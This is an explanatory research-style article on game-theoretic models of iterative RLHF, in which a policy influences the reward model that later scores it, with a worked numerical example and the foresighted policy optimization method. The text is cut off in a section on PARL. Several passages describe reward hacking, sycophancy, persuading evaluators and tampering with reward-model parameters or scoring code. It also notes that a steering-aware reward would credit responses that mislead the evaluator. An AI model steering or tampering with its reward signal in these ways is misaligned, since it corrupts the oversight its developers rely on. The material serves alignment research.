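# Game-theoretic models of a learner that influences its own reward model

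## The retraining loop, and one example solved for every order of play

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system, usually a language model, towards qualities that people can recognise but cannot easily write down as a formula. People judge samples of the system's output, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and the system then trains against those predictions, which take very little effort to produce. The system in training is the *policy*. For a language model, it is a probability distribution over responses to a prompt, with parameters θ (the network's weights). The second model is the *reward model*, with parameters φ. It takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, the reward. The *evaluator* is the person or model that supplies the judgements. The *true utility*, U, is the quality the designers want, which the reward model only approximates.

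A reward model learns from a limited set of outputs. As training changes the policy, the policy starts to produce outputs unlike any in that set, and the reward model's scores for them become unreliable. Developers respond by collecting new judgements on these outputs and retraining the reward model. This creates a loop in which the policy's outputs become the reward model's training data, and the reward model's scores drive the next change in the policy. The policy therefore partly shapes the scores it will later receive.

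Several groups of researchers now describe this loop with game theory, the study of situations in which each party's best choice depends on what the others choose. A "player" in these models is an optimisation procedure with an objective, and it need not have intentions. Its "choice" is the parameter setting it reaches. The models differ in which player moves first and in each player's objective. Even in a problem small enough to solve by hand, these differences change the predicted outcome from nearly perfect to nearly worthless.

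### How a reward model learns from judgements

The simplest kind of training is pointwise. The evaluator grades each response, and training adjusts the reward model's parameters φ to reduce the squared gap between the model's score and the grade. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) builds most of its theory on pointwise training because it keeps the algebra short. For a prompt x and response y, the loss is ½(r(x, y; φ) − U(x, y))², where r is the reward model's score and U is the evaluator's grade.

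In practice developers mostly collect comparisons. The evaluator sees two responses to one prompt and picks the better. To turn such choices into scores, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, which gives the probability that response y beats response y′ as

P(y beats y′) = exp(r(y)) / (exp(r(y)) + exp(r(y′)))

The probability that y is preferred to y′ depends only on the gap between their scores. Equal scores give y a 50% chance, a gap of 1 in its favor gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Adding the same constant to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged, so a reward model trained this way has no natural zero. Training adjusts φ to make the evaluators' choices more probable. Gauthier and colleagues show that the size of each correction depends on the model's overconfidence. If the reward model gives y a 90% chance against y′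 but evaluators prefer y only 60% of the time, the error is 0.3, and a training step narrows the score gap in proportion to that error.

Below, "pointwise" always means training on grades. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), which describes Meta's chat characters, instead uses the word for a model that scores each response separately but still learns from comparisons through the Bradley-Terry formula.

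### What the policy maximises

The policy's objective has two parts:

J(θ, φ) = E[ r(x, y; φ) ] − β · KL( π(θ) ‖ π₀ )

The first part is the average reward over prompts x and the responses y that the policy π(θ) produces. The second is a penalty for drifting away from a reference policy π₀, typically the model before RLHF. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average over the policy's own responses of the natural logarithm of each response's probability under the policy divided by its probability under π₀. It is zero when the two policies agree. If the policy makes its typical response ten times as probable as π₀ does, the divergence is about 2.3, and with β = 0.2 the penalty is 0.46 units of reward. A smaller β lets the policy move further from π₀ to get high scores, toward responses on which the reward model has less training data.

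Implementations vary in which policy they use as the anchor. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, uses a penalty that pulls the policy towards a moving average of its own recent parameters, so the anchor drifts during training.

### Iterative RLHF

In the simplest arrangement, developers fit the reward model once and then train the policy against it. Iterative RLHF repeats the cycle. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) describes a round in which developers fit the reward model to the comparisons gathered so far, update the policy to maximise that model's reward, then draw pairs of responses from the updated policy and have people mark the better of each pair. The new comparisons are added to the dataset for the next round. The same paper names Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama models among the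 systems in which the method has worked.

How often the reward model gets new data is a matter of degree, and Asghari and her or his co-workers' schedules show the range.

Asghari and colleagues compare three training schedules. Offline RLHF collects every comparison from the starting policy. Periodic RLHF pauses after every 400 batches of 64 prompts (25,600 comparisons) to refit the reward model to all the comparisons gathered so far. Online RLHF adjusts both the policy and the reward model a little after each batch. With a nine-billion-parameter language model as the policy, their best online algorithm matched offline training on 200,000 comparisons while using fewer than 20,000. A larger reward model stood in for the human evaluators. The algorithm also chose its comparisons for their informativeness, so retraining on current outputs explains only part of the gain. They also report that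 earlier online algorithms improve for a while and then "tank", which they prevent by adding a small constant to the policy's training signal. This fix doesn't change how the reward model is trained, so the collapse is weak evidence for any particular account of feedback between the two models.

Meta has run the retraining loop on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, where Nie and colleagues describe 15 generations of models for chat characters. After each release, the team gathers conversations with the deployed model, has annotators rank alternative replies, retrains the reward models and trains the next generation against them. In week-long controlled trials, seven of the eight models released to the public raised engagement, by up to 19.4% on the team's measure of depth. This shows that the loop can improve engagement, its target, over many rounds, but not that users were better off.

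Retraining is meant to keep the reward model's scores relevant as the policy changes. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) trains the reward model partly on comparisons between outputs of the newest policy and its predecessor, so that it follows the shift in outputs, and partly on older data, so that it does not forget. Dropping either kind of data made the policy worse. *EvoLM* (2026) keeps the judge fixed and instead retrains a generator of written grading criteria on pairs of the policy's outputs. *Evidence-Augmented Policy Optimization with Reward Co-Evolution for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) fine-tunes the reward model on the policy's reasoning attempts that pass a check. In both of these designs, the policy still generates training data for the system that will later score it.

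### Why the reward model's loss depends on the policy

The reward model has its own objective, a loss that it minimises:

L(θ, φ) = E[ ℓ(x, y; φ) ] + Ω(φ), with y drawn from π(θ)

Here ℓ is the error on a single response, such as the squared gap above, and Ω is a mild penalty on large parameters. The error ℓ does not depend directly on the policy's parameters θ, but they enter because the average is taken over responses that the policy produces. Changing the policy therefore changes the examples used to fit the reward model, and so changes the best φ. The same happens with comparisons, where the examples are pairs of responses. Gauthier and colleagues draw one response from the policy and one from the reference, while Asghari and colleagues draw both from the current policy, so θ enters twice.

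An example with one number on each side makes the dependence visible. Let the policy's output be a single quantity y, say how assertive an answer is, with y = 0 for the manner of the starting model and negative values for a more tentative one. True utility is a hill with its top at y = 2:

U(y) = 10 · exp(−0.3(y − 2)²)

The starting manner has utility U(0) = 3.01, the best has utility 10, and too much assertiveness is as bad as too little. The reward model is a straight line through the origin, r = wy, with one adjustable weight w. It is *misspecified*, meaning that no value of w reproduces the true utility. It learns by minimising ½(wy − U(y))² at the y the policy chooses.

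The example is a one-variable version of a simulation by Gauthier and colleagues, in which the output has 50 coordinates and only three matter to the evaluator. The height of the hill, the 0.3 and the value of β come from their paper, but the solutions below are new calculations.

If the policy settles on y = 1, the evaluator honestly reports U(1) = 7.41, and the fitted line has slope w = 7.41. If it settles on y = 3, the evaluator again reports 7.41, because both points lie one unit from the peak of U, but the fitted line has slope w = 2.47. The same evaluator gives the same grade in both cases, but the reward model is three times as steep in the first.

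Keeping old data reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. The online procedure in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) retains every past comparison, as periodic RLHF does, whereas L as written contains only the current policy's outputs. If the reward model in the example trains on both y = 1 and y = 3, its best weight is 2.96. It then scores y = 1 at 2.96 and y = 3 at 8.89, although the correct score for both is 7.41. Adding an output at another y would change the weight again.

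### Three routes of influence

The policy can affect its later scores in more than one way, and an argument that holds for one route can fail for another.

In *selection*, the route just shown, the policy determines which outputs the evaluator judges. This can change the reward model's parameters even when every label is accurate.

*Persuasion* changes the labels themselves. A flattering answer, or a wrong answer whose error is well hidden, can lead the evaluator to record a higher grade than the true utility warrants. In the example, the reward model would then learn from another curve, V(y), instead of U(y). User reactions carry this risk when they serve as training signals, because a reply can prompt another message without having been useful. Nie and colleagues trained models to predict whether a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes, or would react with a heart or a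 thumbs-up. They found such signals noisy, kept only two of the five they tried for selecting training data, and relied mainly on trained annotators.

In *interference*, the policy bypasses labels and alters the stored judgements, the reward model's parameters or the program that reports the score. In the example, it would overwrite w directly.

J and L describe selection. They include persuasion only if one replaces the true utility with whatever the evaluator can be persuaded to say, and they include no action that amounts to interference. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that their analysis gives a causal mechanism for sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell people what they want to hear. But the labels in their equations are the true utility or the true preference probability, so the mechanism covers flattery that the reward model overrates, but not flattery that deceives the evaluator.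 The solutions below involve only selection.

### Both players move at once

The example still needs a penalty for leaving the reference policy, set here to 0.1y². Gauthier and colleagues prove that when the reference is a standard normal distribution and the policy produces y with a tiny fixed spread, the KL term acts on the policy as a penalty of β/2 · y², which is 0.1y² for β = 0.2. The policy's objective is then wy − 0.1y².

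A *best response* is a player's optimal choice given what the other player has chosen. The policy's best response to a weight w is the output y at which an extra unit adds as much reward as cost. This happens when w = 0.2y, so y = 5w. The reward model's best response to an output y is the weight that puts the line through the observed point, w = U(y)/y.

A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of choices in which each player best-responds to the other's, taking it as fixed. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, a reference work that translates between game theory and reinforcement learning, reads it as the point where one more round of improvement by any single player changes nothing. Substituting one best response into the other gives

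U(y) = 0.2y²

This equation has one positive solution, y ≈ 3.96 with w ≈ 0.79. True utility there is about 3.14 out of a possible 10, barely better than the 3.01 at the untrained starting point, because the policy has moved far past the optimum.

Yet at this equilibrium the reward model correctly predicts the evaluator's report of 3.14. Its slope is wrong. The line rises by 0.79 for each unit of y, while true utility at that point falls at a rate of 3.70. Retraining corrects the line's height at the policy's current position, but the policy responds to the slope. More data from the same point would match the model's prediction, so the harmful slope would remain.

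A second solution lies on the other side of zero, at y ≈ −1.33 with w ≈ −0.27 and a true utility of about 0.36. Here the reward model rewards tentativeness, the policy is tentative, and the predicted reward exactly matches the resulting low grade. A third, degenerate solution lies at y = 0. With w = 0, the predicted reward is the same for every y, so the policy has no incentive to move. With y = 0, every weight predicts a reward of zero, so the reward model's error is 3.01 whatever the weight. Even a tiny change in y upsets this solution. At y = 0.1, the best-fitting weight jumps to about 34.

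The same equation, utility equal to β times the squared distance from the origin, also appears in the larger model. Gauthier and colleagues analyse an idealised process in which the policy responds exactly and the reward model takes gradient steps. Without weight decay (a steady shrinking of the parameters), the resting point of this process satisfies the equation. They prove that, under conditions on step size and starting point, this point lies beyond the best point on the line along which the process travels. Whether repeated retraining settles at such a point is a question of performative stability, which means that a policy is optimal for the environment it has induced.

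### The policy moves first

When one player commits before the other, the first is called the *leader* and the second the *follower*. The leader takes the follower's reply into account when choosing, and the follower best-responds to that choice. The leader's optimal commitment and the follower's best response to it form a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg. If the follower is indifferent between several replies, the definition needs a tie-breaking rule. Garrido-Merchán distinguishes a strong version, which breaks ties in the leader's favor, from a weak version, which breaks them against the leader.

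With the policy as leader, the reward model will fit a line through whatever point the policy picks. The reward at any y other than zero is therefore U(y) itself, and the policy's problem becomes

maximise U(y) − 0.1y²

The solution is y ≈ 1.94, with a true utility of about 9.99. The penalty keeps y slightly below 2. The policy also scores higher on its own objective, with 9.61 compared to 1.57 in the best simultaneous solution.

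The weight at this equilibrium is about 5.16. A policy that treated that weight as fixed would move to y ≈ 25.8, where its objective would be about 67 under that weight but true utility would be practically zero. The leading policy stays at y ≈ 1.94 because it accounts for how a move would change w. This effect adds a *steering term* to the gradient of the leader's objective, and at y ≈ 1.94 that term exactly cancels the rest of the gradient, which favors a higher y.

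Ordinary RLHF updates a *myopic* policy, whose update treats the reward model's parameters as independent of the policy's behaviour. A *foresighted* policy's update includes its effect on those parameters. Gauthier and colleagues justify the policy-first game by supposing that the reward model trains nearly to convergence between policy updates, which makes it a follower. But a myopic policy still does not act as a leader, which is their complaint about standard methods.

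The follower must also observe the commitment. In the standard game, it sees the leader's policy. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes this convention but departs from it, using a game between two policies in which the follower sees the leader's particular response. A reward model in RLHF falls between these cases because it is trained on a finite sample of the policy's responses. The three cases are equivalent in the example because its policy always produces the same y.

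### The reward side moves first

The opposite order is an equally natural reading of RLHF. Garrido-Merchán treats whoever selects the reward model and the penalty coefficient as the leader and the policy optimiser as the follower. He describes reward hacking, the pursuit of a high score at the expense of what the score was meant to measure, as a follower responding as it should to a badly specified commitment. He counts the relative speed of the two training loops as part of the model because it determines which game is being played. If the reward model is fitted once and the policy is then trained to convergence, the policy is the follower.

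Suppose the designer wants to maximize true utility. The designer knows that the policy will respond with y = 5w, and so picks w = 0.4, which gives y = 2 and the maximum utility of 10. This reward model is a very poor predictor, since it assigns the best possible output a reward of 0.8 where the evaluator would report 10. The policy still chooses that output because the reward model's slope at y = 2 equals the policy's marginal cost there. Retraining the reward model on honest labels would raise the weight from 0.4 to 5 and make a myopic policy choose y = 25.

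Suppose instead that the reward model leads but has the usual objective of low prediction error. As leader, it accounts for the policy's reply and chooses a weight at which the prediction will match the label once the policy has moved. This requires 5w² = U(5w), which with y = 5w is U(y) = 0.2y² again. The error is zero at y ≈ 3.96, where utility is 3.14, and at y ≈ −1.33, where utility is 0.36, and the objective does not favour either solution. It does rule out the degenerate point, where some error remains. It also rules out w = 0.4, the weight that would serve the designers best, because the error there is large.

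| Who commits first, and the goal | Output y | Weight w | Reward wy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 3.96 | 0.79 | 3.14 | 3.14 |
| Nobody, second solution | −1.33 | −0.27 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Nobody, degenerate solution | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.01 |
| Policy: reward minus penalty | 1.94 | 5.16 | 9.99 | 9.99 |
| Reward designer: true utility | 2 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 10 |
| Reward model: low prediction error | 3.96 or −1.33 | 0.79 or −0.27 | 3.14 or 0.36 | 3.14 or 0.36 |

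Garrido-Merchán reports the general result that a leader who can commit to a randomised strategy does at least as well as in any Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game. The table is consistent with this, but the guarantee covers only the leader's own objective. A reward model that aims to predict well gains nothing by leading, because it could already reach zero error in simultaneous play, and the designers gain nothing either.

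A reward designer that maximizes true utility but chooses at the same time as the policy does no better. With the policy's output y taken as fixed, the weight w has no effect on U(y), so every weight is a best response and every pair with y = 5w is an equilibrium. These equilibria include the optimum, y = 2, and points at any distance from it on either side. The designer can put the policy at y = 2 only if it has both the right objective and the first move, so knowing that "the reward side leads" is not enough to predict alignment without also knowing the reward side's objective.

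## The policy as leader: adding its effect on the reward model to its gradient

In the example, true utility was far higher when the policy moved first than when both players moved at once. Part of the reason also applies to larger models. The gradient for a leading policy is the ordinary policy gradient plus one extra term.

### Why the policy might go first

The order of events in retraining favours this reading, because developers can't fit the reward model until the policy has produced outputs.

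Another reason to treat the policy as the leader is that the reward model exists to support it. *Bilevel Policy Optimization with Nyström Hypergradients* (Prakash, He and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar argument about actor-critic methods, a family of reinforcement learning algorithms. The actor is the policy, and the critic is a second network that predicts how much reward the policy will go on to collect. Standard algorithms update the two at the same time. The paper instead nests fitting the critic inside the actor's optimization problem, because the critic exists only to help the actor improve.

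The best argument concerns what a leading policy ends up maximising. Suppose that the reward model trains on grades by squared error, and that one of its parameters is a constant b added to every score. At the best fit, no change in b reduces the loss, so the prediction errors average to zero over the policy's outputs. Once the reward model has adapted to a policy, that policy's average reward equals its average true utility:

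E[ r(x, y; φ*(θ)) ] = E[ U(x, y) ]

Here φ*(θ) is the reward model's parameters after it is refitted to a policy with parameters θ. The leader's objective is therefore average true utility minus the KL penalty. This holds however crude the reward model is otherwise, provided the labels are honest and b is exempt from any penalty on large parameters. A leading policy cannot gain on average from the reward model's errors, because the refit removes the average error before the policy is scored. A myopic policy can gain from them, because its update uses scores from a reward model fitted to its earlier outputs. The line in the running example has no constant, but it fits the policy's single output exactly, so its average error is also zero.

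Jacob Makar-Limanov and four co-authors proposed this ordering for RLHF in a 2024 workshop paper, *STA-RLHF* ("Stackelberg aligned" RLHF). The workshop reviewed its papers but published no proceedings (CoCoMARL, *Submission Instructions*, 2024). As Gauthier and colleagues describe it, the paper makes the policy the leader and the reward model the follower, and trains them with nested gradients. In a nested scheme, an inner loop fits the follower to the leader's current choice, and an outer loop then updates the leader. Gauthier and colleagues call the method heuristic because it does not work out analytically how refitting the reward model changes the policy's objective. Four of the five STA-RLHF authors also worked on the actor-critic paper, which does compute the leader's full gradient.

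Models that treat the policy as the leader can have different followers. *Stackelberg Self-Annotation* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also has the policy lead, but its follower is a worst-case distribution of preferences, which makes the policy robust to noisy labels. In the derivation below, the follower must fit a reward model to the policy's outputs.

### Differentiating through the refit

The leader maximises F(θ) = J(θ, φ*(θ)). The policy's parameters affect F directly, by changing the outputs, and indirectly, by changing the reward model that scores them. The chain rule separates the two effects:

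dF/dθ = ∂J/∂θ + ∂J/∂φ · dφ*/dθ

The derivative ∂J/∂θ, taken with φ fixed, is the ordinary policy gradient. The product after the plus sign is the steering term. Standard software computes ∂J/∂θ and ∂J/∂φ easily, but dφ*/dθ is harder because φ* is the result of an entire training run. One could differentiate through every step of that run, but Prakash and colleagues note that this takes a lot of memory and has proved unstable in practice.

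Gauthier and colleagues use implicit differentiation instead, which needs only the end point of the run. At the best fit, the reward model's loss has zero gradient with respect to φ:

∂L/∂φ (θ, φ*(θ)) = 0

If θ changes a little, the refit moves φ* so that the equation still holds. The derivative of the left-hand side with respect to θ must therefore also be zero:

∂²L/∂φ² · dφ*/dθ + ∂²L/∂φ∂θ = 0

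Solving for the unknown gives

dφ*/dθ = −H⁻¹ · ∂²L/∂φ∂θ, where H = ∂²L/∂φ²

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to φ, and measures how sharply the loss rises as φ moves away from the best fit. The mixed derivative ∂²L/∂φ∂θ measures how much a change in the policy changes the slope of the loss at the current fit. The flatter the loss is around that fit, the further a given change in slope moves φ*. The formula requires H to be invertible. Gauthier and colleagues ensure this by assuming that the loss is strongly convex in φ, an assumption that neural networks generally violate.

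In the example, every quantity is a single number. The loss is ½(wy − U(y))², so H = y². At the best fit, the mixed derivative is (w − U′(y)) · y, where U′ is the slope of true utility. The formula then gives

dw*/dy = (U′(y) − w) / y

The policy's objective is J = wy − 0.1y², so ∂J/∂w = y. Multiplying this by dw/dy, the policy's effect on the reward model's slope, gives the steering term U′(y) − w. Since w = U(y)/y, this equals U′(y) − U(y)/y, the gap between the true slope of utility and the slope of the reward model. Adding it to the ordinary gradient, w − 0.2y, gives U′(y) − 0.2y, which is the slope of U(y) − 0.1y², the function that the leading policy maximises.

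| Output y | Ordinary gradient | Steering term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.21 | −2.96 | 4.24 |
| 1.94 | 4.77 | −4.77 | 0 |
| 3.96 | 0 | −4.50 | −4.50 |

At the simultaneous equilibrium, y ≈ 3.96, the ordinary gradient is zero, so a myopic policy doesn't move. The steering term there is about −4.5, which pushes y back towards the best output, y = 2. At y = 1, where the policy should become more assertive, the steering term reduces the upward gradient but leaves it positive.

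Gauthier and colleagues call the failure of myopic training to reach the leader's equilibrium "alignment collapse". They suggest that auditors could detect it by monitoring the steering term, which stays away from zero after the ordinary gradient has vanished. In the example, an auditor would need to know U′(3.96), and so would need the evaluator's grades for at least a few outputs near the one the policy produces.

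### Influence functions and the effective reward

The formula for dφ*/dθ gives the total movement of the reward model without attributing it to particular responses. *Influence functions*, a tool from robust statistics, do the attribution. Take a fitted reward model, give one response a small extra weight ε in the training loss, and refit. The influence of that response is the rate at which the best parameters change as ε rises from zero:

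I(x, y) = −H⁻¹ · ∂ℓ(x, y; φ*)/∂φ

Suppose the policy is at y ≈ 3.96 with w ≈ 0.79. The line predicts a grade of 2.77 for the output y = 3.5, but the evaluator would give it 5.09. This output's influence on w is 0.52, so including it in the training data with a weight of 0.01 raises w by about 0.005. For y = 4.5, the line predicts 3.57, the evaluator would give 1.53, and the influence is −0.58.

A change in the policy makes some responses more probable and others less so, which reweights the reward model's training data. Gauthier and colleagues show that the movement of the reward model is the sum of these reweightings:

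dφ*/dθ = E[ I(x, y) · ∂log π(y|x)/∂θ ]

The derivative of log π(y|x) is the direction in which θ must move to make response y more probable. To obtain the steering term, multiply by ∂J/∂φ. The KL penalty does not contain φ, so ∂J/∂φ is just the average of ∂r/∂φ over the policy's outputs, written ḡ:

steering term = E[ (ḡ · I(x, y)) · ∂log π(y|x)/∂θ ]

Apart from the KL penalty, the ordinary policy gradient has the same form, with the reward r(x, y; φ*) in place of ḡ · I(x, y). The two therefore add up to an ordinary policy gradient for a different reward:

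r̃(x, y) = r(x, y; φ*) + ḡ · I(x, y)

This is the *effective reward*. The added quantity measures how much the average score of the policy's current outputs would rise if the reward model trained a little more on response y. With honest labels, responses that the reward model underrates get most of the credit, and overrated responses lose reward. The formula would also credit a response that raises later scores by misleading the evaluator.

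The example shows the correction at work, with the policy still at y ≈ 3.96, where ḡ is also 3.96:

| Candidate y | Reward wy | Influence on w | Effective reward | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 2.77 | 0.52 | 4.82 | 5.09 |
| 3.96 | 3.14 | 0 | 3.14 | 3.14 |
| 4.5 | 3.57 | −0.58 | 1.26 | 1.53 |

The effective reward corrects the reward model's ranking of these outputs. The policy's current output has no influence on the fit, because the fitted line already passes through it. The steering term comes entirely from how neighbouring outputs would change the fit if the policy produced them.

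The effective reward depends on θ and is accurate only near the policy's current behaviour. If we freeze it at y ≈ 3.96 and maximise it with the usual penalty, the policy moves to about 2.48. If we recompute the reward there and maximise again, the policy moves to about 2.15, and further rounds converge on the leader's solution, 1.94.

Suppose that the reward is linear in the parameters φ and includes the constant b, and that training uses squared error with no penalty on large parameters. Then ḡ · I(x, y) equals U(x, y) − r(x, y; φ*), so the effective reward of every response is its true utility. This result strongly supports foresight, but computing a response's influence requires the evaluator's grade, because the influence depends on the reward model's error on that response. A developer who had grades for all the responses used in training could train the policy on those grades directly.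 Developers use reward models because they have too few grades to do that.

### Comparisons instead of grades

The derivation also works for comparisons, with the reward model's overconfidence about a pair taking the place of its error on a grade. If y comes from the policy and y′ from the reference policy, the influence of the pair is

I(x, y, y′) = −H⁻¹ · (overconfidence in y over y′) · ∂(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))/∂φ

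The effective reward of y is its reward plus the average of ḡ · I(x, y, y′) over the possible y′. Gauthier and colleagues note that a further steering term appears if y′ also comes from a policy that changes with θ, as in training on pairs from the current policy.

The argument from the constant b fails when the reward model learns from comparisons, because such a model has no natural zero and the data never fix b. A leading policy's average reward then need not equal its average true utility, even with accurate labels. The gradient formula is still correct for maximising the leader's objective, but that objective no longer has the same guaranteed link to what the designers want.

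### When the steering term vanishes

Suppose the reward model equals U on everything the policy may produce. For grades, the derivative of each response's loss is (r − U) · ∂r/∂φ, which is zero when r = U. Every influence is then zero, the effective reward equals the ordinary reward, and myopic and foresighted updates agree. The same holds for comparisons if the reward model gives every pair the correct probability. In both cases, making a response more common adds data that the reward model already predicts perfectly, so refitting doesn't change the model.

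The agreement must extend beyond the policy's current outputs, because at y ≈ 3.96 the line fits the current output exactly but the steering term is still −4.5.

Agreement everywhere is sufficient but not necessary. If the example's reward model includes a constant, so that r = wy + b, and the policy's output varies slightly around its average, the best-fitting line follows the local slope of true utility. With the policy near 3.96, the fitted slope is about −3.70, and the ordinary gradient alone moves the policy back. The policy settles close to 1.94, the same as the leader's resting point, although the line still describes U poorly as a whole. The result depends on whether the reward model's errors vary systematically with the changes that the policy can make.

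This narrows the claim that dropping the steering term causes alignment collapse. Dropping it does harm when the reward model is too rigid, or has too little varied data, to estimate the local slope accurately. Gauthier and colleagues' own simulations support this, since a larger reward model largely removed the collapse.

In actor-critic training, the critic predicts the policy's own future reward, so even a perfect critic must change whenever the policy does. A reward model has a fixed target, U, so a perfect one can stay the same while the policy changes. Because of this difference, the evidence that foresight helps an actor does not transfer directly to a policy trained against a reward model.

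The steering term also vanishes when nobody retrains the reward model. With φ frozen, the policy has no effect on its later scores, so the ordinary gradient is the leader's whole gradient, but the policy can still move towards outputs that the reward model overrates. Retaining old data when retraining weakens the steering term without removing it. If the current policy's outputs make up a tenth of the training set, the mixed derivative contains only a tenth of their effect. A small steering term can therefore mean either that the reward model is accurate or that it is slow to respond.

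### Foresighted policy optimization

Gauthier and colleagues turn the effective reward into a training method, *foresighted policy optimization* (FPO). It adds a correction R to the reward of each response, multiplied by a coefficient γ that developers choose. The method comes in three forms:

| Form | Correction R for a response y | What it leaves out | Needs true utility for y? |
|---|---|---|---|
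| Exact | ḡ · I(x, y) | Nothing | Yes |
| Relaxed | −(r − U) · ‖∂r/∂φ‖² | The Hessian, the effect on other outputs, the full refit | Yes |
| Lookahead | Latest score of y minus its previous score | All of the above, and the error on y itself | No |

With γ = 1, the exact correction reproduces the leader's gradient if the reward model is at its best fit and the correction is treated as a fixed reward for each response. The correction is hard to compute because it includes the inverse Hessian, and a reward model with a million parameters has a Hessian with a trillion entries. Prakash and colleagues address the same problem in actor-critic training with the Nyström method, which uses a sample of the Hessian's columns to build an approximation that takes less computation.

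The relaxed form avoids the Hessian by making three substitutions. It replaces H with the identity matrix, as if the loss curved equally in every direction. It replaces ḡ, the average over the policy's outputs, with the derivative ∂r/∂φ for the individual response. And it uses the reward model's current parameters instead of waiting for the refit. Gauthier and colleagues show that the result matches TracIn, a method that estimates a training example's effect from a single gradient step. Here it estimates how training on a response would change that response's own score. This requires one additional gradient evaluation per response.

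In the example, the relaxed correction is −(wy − U(y)) · y². Its slope at the fitted weight is

y² · (U′(y) − w)

which is y² times the exact steering term. The factor comes from replacing the Hessian, whose value here is y², with 1. The corrected gradient therefore matches the leader's only where γy² = 1. That requires γ ≈ 0.064 at y ≈ 3.96 and γ ≈ 0.27 at y ≈ 1.94, so no single value is right along the whole path. The choice of γ also determines where training comes to rest:

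| γ | Resting output y | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (myopic) | 3.96 | 3.14 |
| 0.01 | 3.51 | 5.05 |
| 0.1 | 2.38 | 9.57 |
| 0.27 | 1.94 | 9.99 |
| 1 | 1.39 | 8.95 |

The correction helps over a wide range of γ, which is encouraging because nobody would know the ideal value in advance. If γ is too large, the correction overshoots and leaves the policy too tentative.

Replacing ḡ with the response's own derivative makes no difference at the policy's current output, but elsewhere it can reverse the sign of the correction. Suppose again that the policy is at y ≈ 3.96, and take the candidate output y = −1. The line gives it a score of −0.79, below its true utility of 0.67. Training on it would lower w, which raises the score at −1 but lowers the score at 3.96. The exact correction, which counts the effect on the policy's current output, is −0.37. The relaxed correction, which counts only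 the effect at −1, is +1.46. The relaxed form is therefore safer for small changes to the policy than for large jumps.

The relaxed form also has a simpler interpretation that does not involve foresight. Write g for ‖∂r/∂φ‖². Adding γ times the correction to the reward gives

(1 − γg) · r + γg · U

This is a blend of the reward model's score and the true utility U, and it equals U when γg = 1. In Gauthier and colleagues' simulation with 50 coordinates and a linear reward model, γ is 0.1 and g is 12 at the best output, so γg is 1.2 there and the objective is close to U. A policy trained this way should do better than a myopic one whether or not anticipating the refit is a good idea, because its objective includes the true utility. Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that this form requires the true utility and use it to isolate the effect of steering, but it is a weak test of that effect.

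The lookahead form removes the need for U. If the reward model takes one gradient step on a response, with step size η, the score of that response changes by approximately

−η · (r − U) · ‖∂r/∂φ‖²

which is η times the relaxed correction. The observed change in score can therefore stand in for the unknown error. If the score of a response fell in the last update, the reward model was probably overrating it, and FPO reduces its reward. For comparisons, the method estimates overconfidence from the change in the score gap between two successive versions of the reward model. The step size disappears into γ, so the forms need different coefficients. In their language-model experiment, Gauthier and colleagues use 10 for the relaxed form and 350 for lookahead.

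The approximation relies on updating the reward model on the same response that is being scored. In practice, the policy proposes new responses, and the reward model was last updated on other ones. Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the change in score as an approximate guide.

In the example, the lookahead correction for any candidate y is (w_t − w_{t−1}) · y, where w_t is the latest weight and w_{t−1} the one before it. At the simultaneous equilibrium, the reward model makes no error on the output it trains on and the weight has stopped changing, so the correction is zero for every candidate. It therefore leaves out the errors on neighbouring outputs, which produce the steering term of −4.5. Lookahead FPO can change the path training takes and whether it settles, but y ≈ 3.96 remains a resting point for every value of γ.

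Training on varied samples rarely settles completely, so the correction can still carry information in practice. In the language-model experiment, the lookahead form beat standard RLHF, though by a smaller margin than the relaxed form did. But the lookahead form uses information about how the reward model has just changed, whereas the leader's gradient depends on how the reward model would change if the policy behaved differently. Estimating that response without the true utility would require grades or comparisons for some outputs that the policy does not currently favour.

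## The reward designer as leader

A foresighted policy update accounts for how the reward model will respond. In the opposite ordering, the designers move first and choose a reward knowing that the policy will then optimise it.

Making the designer the leader matches who controls what in practice. Developers choose the reward model, the penalty coefficient β and when to retrain, and the policy's optimiser treats all three as fixed. This order also gives the first move to the party whose goal matters. In the running example, a designer who leads and wants to maximise true utility gets the best possible output, y = 2.

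Economists study the same structure as *contract design*, in which a principal commits to a payment scheme and an agent picks the action that pays best after costs. In *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) treat the reward as the payment, the policy's response as the outcome, and the KL penalty as the agent's cost. They credit Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2019) with explaining reward hacking through incomplete contracts, which leave some situations uncovered and so give the policy gaps to exploit.

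The reward designer commits to the reward's strength as well as its content. Wang and colleagues steered the language model Qwen3-8B with ARGS, a method that uses a reward model to score candidates for each next token. When they raised the reward strength, 1/β, from 0.5 to 2 with the same reward model, the average reward went up, but GPT-4, as judge, rated the steered answers at least as good as the unsteered model's less than 40% of the time. This decline in ratings did not occur when they capped each token's reward at 2.

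### PARL: fitting the reward model to the policy it produces

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *PARL*, present what they believe is the first *bilevel* formulation of RLHF. In a bilevel problem, the solution of one optimisation problem is a constraint on another. Their upper problem chooses the reward model and their lower problem trains the policy:

Upper: choose φ to maximise G(φ) = E[ log P(label; φ) ], with pairs drawn from π(θ*(φ))

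Lower: θ*(φ) maximises the policy's total reward under r(·; φ)

P(label; φ) is the Bradley-Terry probability that the reward model assigns to the evaluator's actual choice. The evaluator compares pairs of trajectories (sequences of states and actions) because the setting is robotics.

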